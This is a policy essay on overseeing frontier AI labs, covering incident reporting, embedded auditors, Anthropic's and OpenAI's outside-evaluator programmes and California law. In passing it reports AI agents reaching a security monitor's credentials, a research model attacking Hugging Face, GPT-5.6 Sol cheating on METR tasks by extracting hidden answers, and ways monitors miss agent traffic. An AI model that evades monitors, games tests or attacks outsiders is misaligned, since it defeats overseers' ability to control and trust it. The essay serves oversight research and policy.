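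Companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, which Chan and colleagues call an unsolved problem. They also say that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. Chan told reporters that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable". In July, the agents also reached credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios, so companies cannot assume that their monitoring tools are secure from the systems they monitor.

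Undetected incidents make the reported numbers hard to interpret. Suppose one company monitors 95% of its agents' activity and reports 12 incidents, while another monitors 10% and reports 2. If both catch every incident in the activity they monitor and incidents are spread evenly, the first company had about 13 and the second about 20. A regulator who looked only at incident counts would investigate the company with fewer incidents, and would give both companies a reason to monitor less. Companies need to report how much activity they monitored along with their incident counts.

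Companies can estimate how much their monitors miss by testing them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest placing an AI system in a realistic copy of the company's research environment, telling it to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws, and recording how often the monitors catch it. If the monitors catch 60 of 100 planted attempts, and the company found 6 real incidents over the same period, a first estimate of the true number is 10. The estimate is too low if real attempts are harder to catch than planted ones, which is likely when a system is trying to avoid detection.

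Outsiders can report some of what companies miss. California's portal accepts reports from the public, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file one even without knowing who had attacked it. An official who also had a report from OpenAI about agents reaching the internet might have connected the two before 20 July. Public reports only help with incidents that have a victim outside the company. If an AI system sabotages safety research or tampers with the training of its successor, nobody outside will notice.

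## What an embedded auditor would be

A company cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed, and it has little incentive to look for weaknesses that would embarrass it. An independent examiner working inside the company could look for them. Chan and colleagues raise this option in one short paragraph after their list of proposed reports and leave nearly all the details open.

The September 2026 paper says that third parties could "audit" or "supervise" a company's research. For auditing, it cites *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), with which it shares three authors: Yoshua Bengio, Sören Mindermann and Girish Sastry. For supervision, it cites a 2025 paper by Peter Wills on regulatory supervision of AI developers. An auditor checks whether a company's statements are true and reports the answer. A supervisor, as in banking, can also press the company to change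 its behaviour. A private firm could audit under a contract, but supervision would in practice need legal powers.

An embedded auditor is an independent examiner who works inside a company with continuing access, checks its claims, and reports to an authority or the public. Others use "embedded" more loosely, and Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI who now leads governance work at the evaluation organisation Transluce, has complained that the term is ambiguous. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, apply it to any assessment with employee-like access, including one METR researcher's three weeks at Anthropic and a six-day investigation at OpenAI. The access is also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's first agreements fall short of what its chief executive promised.

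Chan and colleagues say only that the auditor would examine the company's research and development. Judging by the reports they propose, the auditor could recalculate the share of research that AI does, trace how the company splits its research spending, and check whether anyone reviews the AI agents' work. Chan and colleagues would select companies by their systems' research ability. Brundage and colleagues would include more companies, because they count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The narrower list makes more sense to begin with, since qualified auditors are scarce.

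### How the job differs from similar ones

| Role | Employer | What they see | When they look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester of finished models | Outside organisation or government institute | The model, usually through an interface | Shortly before release |
| Periodic auditor | Outside firm | Records, systems and staff within an agreed scope | On set dates |
| Internal audit team | The company | Potentially almost everything | All year |
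| State inspector | Government | Whatever the law allows | On a schedule, without notice, or continuously |
| Embedded auditor | Outside firm or government body | Systems, staff and documents, much as the company's own senior researchers do | Continuously |

A government employee with a permanent desk at an AI company would be both a state inspector and an embedded auditor.

Testing a finished model comes too late to address the risks of internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two further reasons why such testing is not enough. Many risks depend on how the lab manages the model, including whether monitors cover all its uses. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

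A company's own staff can see nearly everything an embedded auditor could. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how internal teams typically assess first what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. But these teams work for the managers whose decisions they judge, and those managers can also decide what to publish. An outside auditor therefore mainly adds independence, and would add very little if its contract let the company choose the questions and suppress the answers.

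### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Chan and colleagues offer bank and nuclear supervision as models, and both rest on powers that no AI evaluator has under a voluntary agreement.

Federal law lets examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At banks with assets above $500 billion, the OCC keeps examiners on site continuously. They read internal risk reports, meet managers, test samples of loans and controls, and tell the bank in writing what it must fix. If the bank doesn't comply, the OCC can issue binding orders and impose fines. It rotates the examiners in charge of large banks, normally after about five years, and certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

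Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 despite close supervision by the Federal Reserve, which used a method similar to the OCC's. The Federal Reserve's own review the following month concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they did too little to make the bank fix them quickly. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

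The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Its regulations entitle them to the same immediate access as regular plant employees, which is the closest legal precedent for employee-like access at an AI company. The same regulations forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors walk through the plant, watch control-room shifts, observe tests and repairs, and read the plant's own fault reports. The NRC can order a plant to shut down. It normally limits inspectors to seven years at one site.

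In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure coolant. The corrosion had developed over years while inspectors were on site. Later that year, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force concluded that the commission had failed to put together information it already had about the plant and had not properly followed up on experience with similar problems.

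The bank's supervisors knew about many of its problems but pressed too slowly, and the nuclear regulator had the relevant facts but held them in separate places, so lack of access explains neither failure. OpenAI's staff also held the relevant facts in separate places before the attack on Hugging Face, and an embedded auditor could easily make either mistake. How an auditor's findings are acted on therefore deserves as much attention as what the auditor can access.

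Reactors also differ from AI systems because they change slowly and inspectors can check them against detailed written standards. AI companies change their internal systems constantly and have few comparable standards, which leaves more room to argue about whether a finding is a fault. But supervision can be much stricter than in either of these industries. American meat plants, for example, cannot slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is present. A similar rule for AI research might prevent companies from giving agents wider permissions until an auditor had signed off.

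### GovAI's seven design questions

The most detailed plan for AI companies came from GovAI a week before the September 2026 paper. Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
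| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all three, with access equal to that of staff who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When should assessments happen? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | Until continuous access is feasible, on a schedule and after serious incidents or changes |
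| What terms should apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all four in advance |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where should serious concerns go? | No set route, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board; eventually government |

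To test security controls, an evaluator might tell a capable model to try to escape its isolated environment, then see whether anyone notices. To test alignment, evaluators would examine versions of a model saved during training as well as the final one, because bad behaviour can appear midway and then stop being visible. For example, during one stage of o3's training, the rate at which the OpenAI model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%.

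This agenda is about whether a company controls its AI systems, and it leaves out most of what a government would need to detect an intelligence explosion, such as the automation share or the growth of software efficiency. Evaluators would look at how quickly models are improving at research, but mainly to judge whether alignment methods can keep up. Charnock and colleagues mention compliance with future pacing agreements as a possible extension. A government that wanted auditors to verify the reports described earlier would have to add that task explicitly, and would probably need people who know accounting and statistics as well as AI safety.

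### Trade secrets and legal exposure

Companies' most obvious objection is that an outsider with this much access will learn things a competitor would pay for. An evaluator may overhear a conversation or see how a team solves a problem, and an exit search can't remove that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues would limit the danger with company-managed laptops, activity logs, vetting, and restrictions on taking notes out of the building. Experts in patent cases already work under similar restrictions, inspecting source code on secured computers without taking copies.

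The risk that an embedded auditor will leak a company's secrets looks smaller when compared with the alternatives. Remote evaluation often means sending access credentials over the internet, where thieves can steal them. The company's own researchers know more than any auditor and may be able to move directly to a competitor, so an auditor who has to wait a year before joining one could be a smaller risk than an ordinary employee.

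Security rules can also defeat the purpose of the audit. If the company controls the evaluator's notes and escorts the evaluator to every meeting, staff may not speak freely. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators any further access they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with them. This is a sensible default because evaluators can then report the refusals, and a pattern of refusals around one system would be useful information.

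Lawyers may worry more about court orders than about competitors. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report about the breach. An AI auditor's findings could likewise become evidence against the company that invited the auditor in. Under a voluntary system, a company can avoid this risk by refusing to take part, so the most open companies bear the most legal exposure. Charnock and colleagues recognise the problem but direct their recommendations mainly at voluntary arrangements. This unequal exposure is a good argument for the compulsory version that Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider.

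### Independence, payment and staffing

Embedded auditors can lose their independence, because people who share an office for months tend to become friendly and some auditors will hope for a job at the company. Continuous access makes this problem worse, although it also lets auditors learn the company's systems and see whether a fix lasts. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotation, cooling-off periods, disclosure of conflicts, and having colleagues who don't work at the company review the embedded team's findings. Outside review seems the most practical safeguard because it doesn't require replacing auditors who have just learned how the company works.

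The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions for credible assessments:

- Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Companies admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
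- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Companies get only a limited time to request redactions, and only for reasons such as security or privacy.
- Companies cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding continues even after such conclusions.
- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

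Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan both signed, though Narayanan thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely. Their agreement is good evidence that the case for embedded evaluators doesn't depend on expecting one.

The condition on funding is the hardest to meet. If the host pays, an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to soften the report, even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but that rule doesn't remove the organisation's own interest in being invited back. Brundage and colleagues want auditors and companies to urgently explore other payment models.

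The OCC and the NRC are also funded largely by fees from the industries they oversee, but the law sets those fees, and a nuclear operator cannot choose a more lenient inspector. A compulsory levy on frontier developers, with a public body assigning the auditors, would work the same way. Until a law exists, a company could pay for several years in advance or pay into a fund that other people control. Either would help, but the company could still choose not to renew the arrangement.

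Few people are also available to do the work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI examining alignment. Putting a similar team at each of five companies for each of GovAI's three areas would take 90 people. That isn't many for a regulator, but it is a lot for a handful of small evaluation organisations that also have other research to do. Strict independence rules shrink the pool further, since many qualified people have worked for an AI company or would like to. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer disclosing conflicts of interest to banning everyone who has one.

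Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract to specialists. They also propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the non-profit body that oversees American accounting firms. Accreditation would make it safer to expand quickly, but it would take time to set up, and a strict early standard could restrict the work to existing organisations.

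### What an audit can establish

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments in which the developer states a safety claim and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove it. OpenAI has similarly said that the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the test addresses. Organising assessments around claims prevents a common problem, where readers of a report learn that a lot of testing was done but not what they may conclude from it.

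Apollo works out the claims for one danger, AI systems that try to subvert the people and processes controlling them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says that a developer needs to be able to make four claims with confidence:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
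4. Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

An outsider testing the finished model can address the second claim, but the other three need evidence from inside the lab. For example, Anthropic reported that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Such an error can teach a model to hide what it is thinking, which undermines the fourth claim. An auditor could find the error by reading the training configuration. This matters for monitoring because, in METR's tests, monitors caught an average of 80% of bad behaviour when they had access to a model's reasoning, compared with 52% when they did not.

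A claim-based audit can miss anything the company has not made a claim about, and a company can choose claims that are easy to prove. Apollo's list avoids part of this problem because it would apply to every developer. Auditors should also be free to choose their own tests and follow up on unexpected findings, as Brundage and Charnock recommend.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state how much confidence readers should have in it. Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels:

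- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice as of January 2026. Auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI generally.
- Level 2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
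- Level 3 takes still fewer of the company's statements for granted. They did not consider it feasible yet.
- Level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It was not feasible either.

An embedded auditor who sees only the logs the company chooses to provide may have less reliable evidence than a visitor who can collect them independently, so a permanent desk at the company doesn't automatically put an audit at a high level. Even a good embedded audit today would not rule out that the company was hiding a whole project. That is a serious limit for anyone worried about a secret intelligence explosion, though hiding one from a resident auditor would require many employees to cooperate.

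### Following one claim through

Suppose a company says that it monitors at least 99.9% of its AI agents' activity. This resembles OpenAI's report that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, a figure that gave no hint of the unmonitored tests behind the Hugging Face incident. In an invented case, an audit of the claim could go as follows:

1. The auditor asks what counts as activity. The company defines it as every task that an agent runs on its computers, about 2 million tasks a month.
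2. The auditor gets the list of tasks from the computing cluster's records and not from the monitoring system, because an unmonitored task would leave no trace there. A random sample of 3,000 tasks contains 45 that no monitor covered, or 1.5%. If the company were right, about 3 would be typical.
3. All 45 turn out to be security evaluations. Staff explain that they left evaluations out when they calculated the 99.9%. The auditor also tests whether an agent could avoid monitoring deliberately. At Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting could make the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that monitors were much less likely to see it.
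4. The auditor concludes that the claim fails as stated. Monitors covered all the ordinary tasks in the sample, but none of the security evaluations, where agents may have fewer safeguards. The senior employee responsible for safety receives this finding the same day.
5. The company checks the draft report for factual errors and asks to remove the name of a security tool. The auditor agrees, but keeps the 1.5% figure and tells readers that the redaction does not affect the conclusion. The quarterly report includes the company's plan for a repair.
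6. The company misses its own deadline, so the auditor takes the finding to the board. If the board does nothing either, the auditor informs a government body, provided that a law or the contract allows it.
7. After the repair, the auditor draws a new sample. If monitors covered all 3,000 tasks, the auditor could be about 95% confident that the true gap was no more than 0.1%.

The government step is the weakest part of GovAI's plan. Charnock and colleagues want it for serious concerns that other mechanisms have failed to address, but only as embedded assessments mature. Until then, the final decision usually rests with the company's board. Publishing findings puts some pressure on the board, but publishing an unfixed weakness may also help attackers. In the most urgent cases, it would be safer to report confidentially to a government body with the power to act. Each stage of that process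 would need a deadline, or findings could pile up as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

### Checking work done at machine speed

Sampling is a partial answer to the objection that people cannot keep up with AI systems. An auditor needs to sample about 3,000 tasks to check the 99.9% claim, whether the company runs 2 million tasks a month or 200 million. Checking how a control works also takes less work than checking everything that passes through it.

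Random samples are much worse at finding rare sabotage. If 5 of the 2 million tasks involved attempts to corrupt an experiment, a sample of 3,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. The auditor would have to search for suspicious activity, and with that many tasks, AI tools would have to do most of the searching. These tools are expensive. Charnock and colleagues put the cost of AI analysis in the Hugging Face investigation at roughly $400,000. The tools are also unreliable, and testing them with planted examples of sabotage won't show how often they miss kinds that nobody has thought of.

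Brundage and colleagues also argue that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. They want each conclusion to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For the monitoring claim, these might include the agents' permissions and the rules for choosing which tasks to monitor. The company's systems could alert the auditor whenever either changed.

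Even a quick alert may come too late, because monitors often review an agent's actions after it has taken them. For a few decisions, such as starting a large training run or giving agents access to model weights, a company could make the AI systems wait until a person had checked the evidence. This would slow research a little now. During an intelligence explosion, the same wait would hold up much more research, and companies would face more pressure to shorten the check or hand it to another AI system.

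## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies had already promised to admit outside evaluators when Chan and colleagues published their paper. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We must pace the frontier", an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Apollo Research describes embedded evaluators as the first step in his plan. Amodei offered to place them inside Anthropic with access like an employee's and compared them to resident bank examiners. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

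By early December, METR had a team at Anthropic on terms fairly close to those Amodei had promised. OpenAI had signed up four organisations on much narrower terms and was already arguing in public with one of them.

Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the Accord to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could satisfy that wording by hiring a consultancy to test a finished model for a week. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

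### An earlier review: GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful baseline. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR used the model through an API, the interface that outside software uses. It could read the model's raw reasoning and also tested a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It relied on OpenAI's questionnaire answers and the incidents OpenAI shared to learn about events inside the company.

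The main measurement failed because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks 11.3 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks over 270 hours long if it counted as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

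METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because other benchmark scores were not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied those scores, so the conclusion that would matter most to a government worried about an intelligence explosion depended in part on the company's own figures.

OpenAI's approval of the text seems to have done little harm in this case. METR understood that OpenAI was checking the text for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the review as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR also said it would need deep access to internal systems to find out whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitors.

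### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team that kind of access. The fullest account of the terms comes from the Japanese journalist Akinai (春夏冬) (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR employees received company hardware, desks, and access to roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. They can watch a model in training and see the safeguards at work. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. It has not announced an end date for the arrangement.

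Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. METR also works with other companies and could accidentally leak a design, and Anthropic argues that architecture rarely matters to a risk assessment. When it does matter, staff can share it with explicit approval. Restricting access to architecture is reasonable for a study of whether models misbehave. It is less suited to the reports that Chan and colleagues want, because an auditor checking a claimed fourfold efficiency gain may need to know which design produced it.

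Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers:

- In the first tier, Anthropic decides what information a narrow study needs, and the evaluator can publish only with its approval.
- In the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in certain predefined categories, but the evaluator may say publicly whether the removal was justified.
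- In the third, the evaluator has employee-like access and the same publication rights as in the second. METR is the only one there so far.

Anthropic therefore can't veto a METR report. But it makes the final decision on whether a fact belongs to a protected category, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also notes. If Anthropic removed the evidence behind a finding, readers would have to learn of the removal from METR, which is allowed to describe the access and information it received.

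### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR published three reports on Anthropic in the three weeks after the announcement, all under earlier agreements that gave Anthropic more control over the text than the new terms do. The reports still show what inside information can add.

On 20 October METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misaligned models. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR changed no conclusions at Anthropic's request. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a high risk if there were one, according to Akinai.

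METR had read the private version of Anthropic's report, which gave examples of worrying behaviour and described how the monitors had responded. From those examples, METR concluded that two routes by which AI could sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitors weaker, than the public information suggested. This is some of the best evidence that inside access can change an evaluator's conclusions. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had removed from the public version and have people attack the whole monitoring system to look for gaps.

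The November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research took more work. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

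Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The internal data allowed METR to rule out this explanation, which outsiders could not have done. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It reached these conclusions without unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

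Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Redaction does more damage when evidence is ambiguous, because another expert might have read the same data differently. METR partly made up for this with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

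So far, close contact does not seem to have made METR lenient. In May it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote in its summary that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Five months later Anthropic gave METR wider access, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But METR now has more to lose if it falls out with Anthropic, so its first report under the new terms will be a better test of whether close contact makes it lenient.

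### Accenture and SecureBio

Anthropic's first partner under Amodei's plan was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. This spending could do a lot to ease the shortage of evaluators.

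The partnership fits poorly with Anthropic's own definition of independence, under which an evaluator holds no equity in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. One client's fees may hardly matter to a firm of Accenture's size, but they could matter a great deal to the team doing the evaluations. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so findings that frighten customers could hurt that business. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would also require Accenture to have no other significant business with Anthropic.

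The other partners have narrower access and weaker publication rights than METR. The evaluator with the clearest financial reason to be lenient is therefore less free to publish than METR, which took no money for its November assessment. This seems backwards. If Anthropic has to pay an evaluator, it could at least give that evaluator the right to publish without approval.

The lower tiers are still useful. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed the chemical and biological section of the February risk report in a pilot it published in July. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with the company that the risk from known weapons was very low but not negligible, and that the risk from new ones was low, with considerable uncertainty. Anthropic had the right to block that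 review too. SecureBio is now reviewing the same section of the August report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. Their subjects differ:

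| Assessor | Main subject | What it may examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
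| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Faults that show up inside a model during training | The internal workings of models |

METR can set its own priorities within that one training run, and it also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to test the company's monitors. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is only loosely outside scrutiny.

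Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organisation's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

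Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Transluce's team will have at least one such model to study. The second restriction is more serious because it would have barred Transluce from publishing any findings about the unreleased research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

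### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research has the most ambitious assignment. Six of its staff are to spend four months at OpenAI testing the four subversion claims discussed earlier, working in two stages. If all six work full time, that is about four times the effort METR put into its November assessment of Anthropic. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and the other on tests, internal use and whether monitors would detect the relevant reasoning.

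OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are clearly better than those of the GPT-5.6 Sol review, under which OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing its conclusion.

The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish anything it learned from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

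Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check to meet a deadline. Apollo would first look for a record of the check. A missing record might mean the team skipped the check, or only that it kept poor records. Apollo would then ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

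There is a case for requiring confirmation, since employees misremember things or see only part of a project, and a careful auditor would look for supporting evidence anyway. The approval list is harder to defend. The company would hear about a conversation before it properly began, so many employees who want to report a problem will decide not to. The AI Evaluator Forum has good reason to ask for private conversations with staff.

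### Does the pilot keep Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She compared the assessors' position to that of an "employee" who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

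An outsider who could search those messages might have connected the scattered warnings before the Hugging Face attack, but one who saw only selected test results and checkpoints probably would not have.

OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said that the assessors get deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

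Ahmad's description may be accurate, but the access it describes is not employee-like, because employees don't usually need their company's permission for each conversation with a colleague. OpenAI started the pilot voluntarily and may still keep Altman's promise in a later phase. Mowshowitz also concludes that the pilot does not meet the promise, though he is glad it exists and thinks the four organisations are good choices.

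The disagreement sharpened on 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Its November announcement detailed access only for the first of the two stages, so part of the dispute may concern what that stage commits OpenAI to. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale doubt whether Apollo can reach a definitive finding under the limits on access.

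If Meinke is right, Apollo Research cannot test most of its four claims. Data from one part of one model's training would not show whether other models had attempted subversion during internal use. The public learned about the problem early because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". That right lets Apollo warn readers, but it doesn't require OpenAI to share more data.

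### Compared with the September paper's proposal

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring outside auditors. Under current programmes, each company decides whom to admit and how much to show them, and can decline to renew an agreement. Anthropic has said that every frontier developer should admit evaluators, and it aims to produce a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

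The programmes also do not send their full findings to any public body. Transluce's unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's executives but is still part of OpenAI's structure. A government body with a duty of confidentiality could receive the same report, along with the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. This would largely address Anthropic's worry about helping other developers, provided the government kept the material secure.

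Only Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside evaluators on published terms like these. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced comparable programmes, so the evaluators can't reassure Anthropic or OpenAI about those rivals.

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Anthropic's rules separate the six-person team from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. The separation protects trade secrets, but it also prevents METR from combining what it knows about the two companies, which limits its ability to reassure each about the other. A regulator that received reports from both companies could compare them.

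OpenAI's four assessors all study alignment and safeguards. None is tasked with measuring how much of OpenAI's research AI does or how fast that share is growing, which is the question that an intelligence explosion raises. METR has measured this at Anthropic, but for OpenAI, outsiders still depend on the figures that the company chooses to release, such as its loss record. Even if OpenAI invited METR to repeat the exercise, the two companies' results might be hard to compare. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, has warned that evaluators' inconsistent methods already cause this problem.

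## How American law compares

Companies can end their voluntary programmes whenever they like, so legal disclosure requirements matter. Chan and colleagues think existing requirements are too weak, because current rules either cover internal research use poorly or name no indicators. The American examples they cite are two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The paper is right about the indicators, since neither act requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI, how it divides its research budget, or how fast its software is improving. The paper's complaint about internal use is only partly fair, because both acts require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks of using their own models internally. Those summaries need only cover risks that could end in mass casualties or enormous damage.

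### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The act, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

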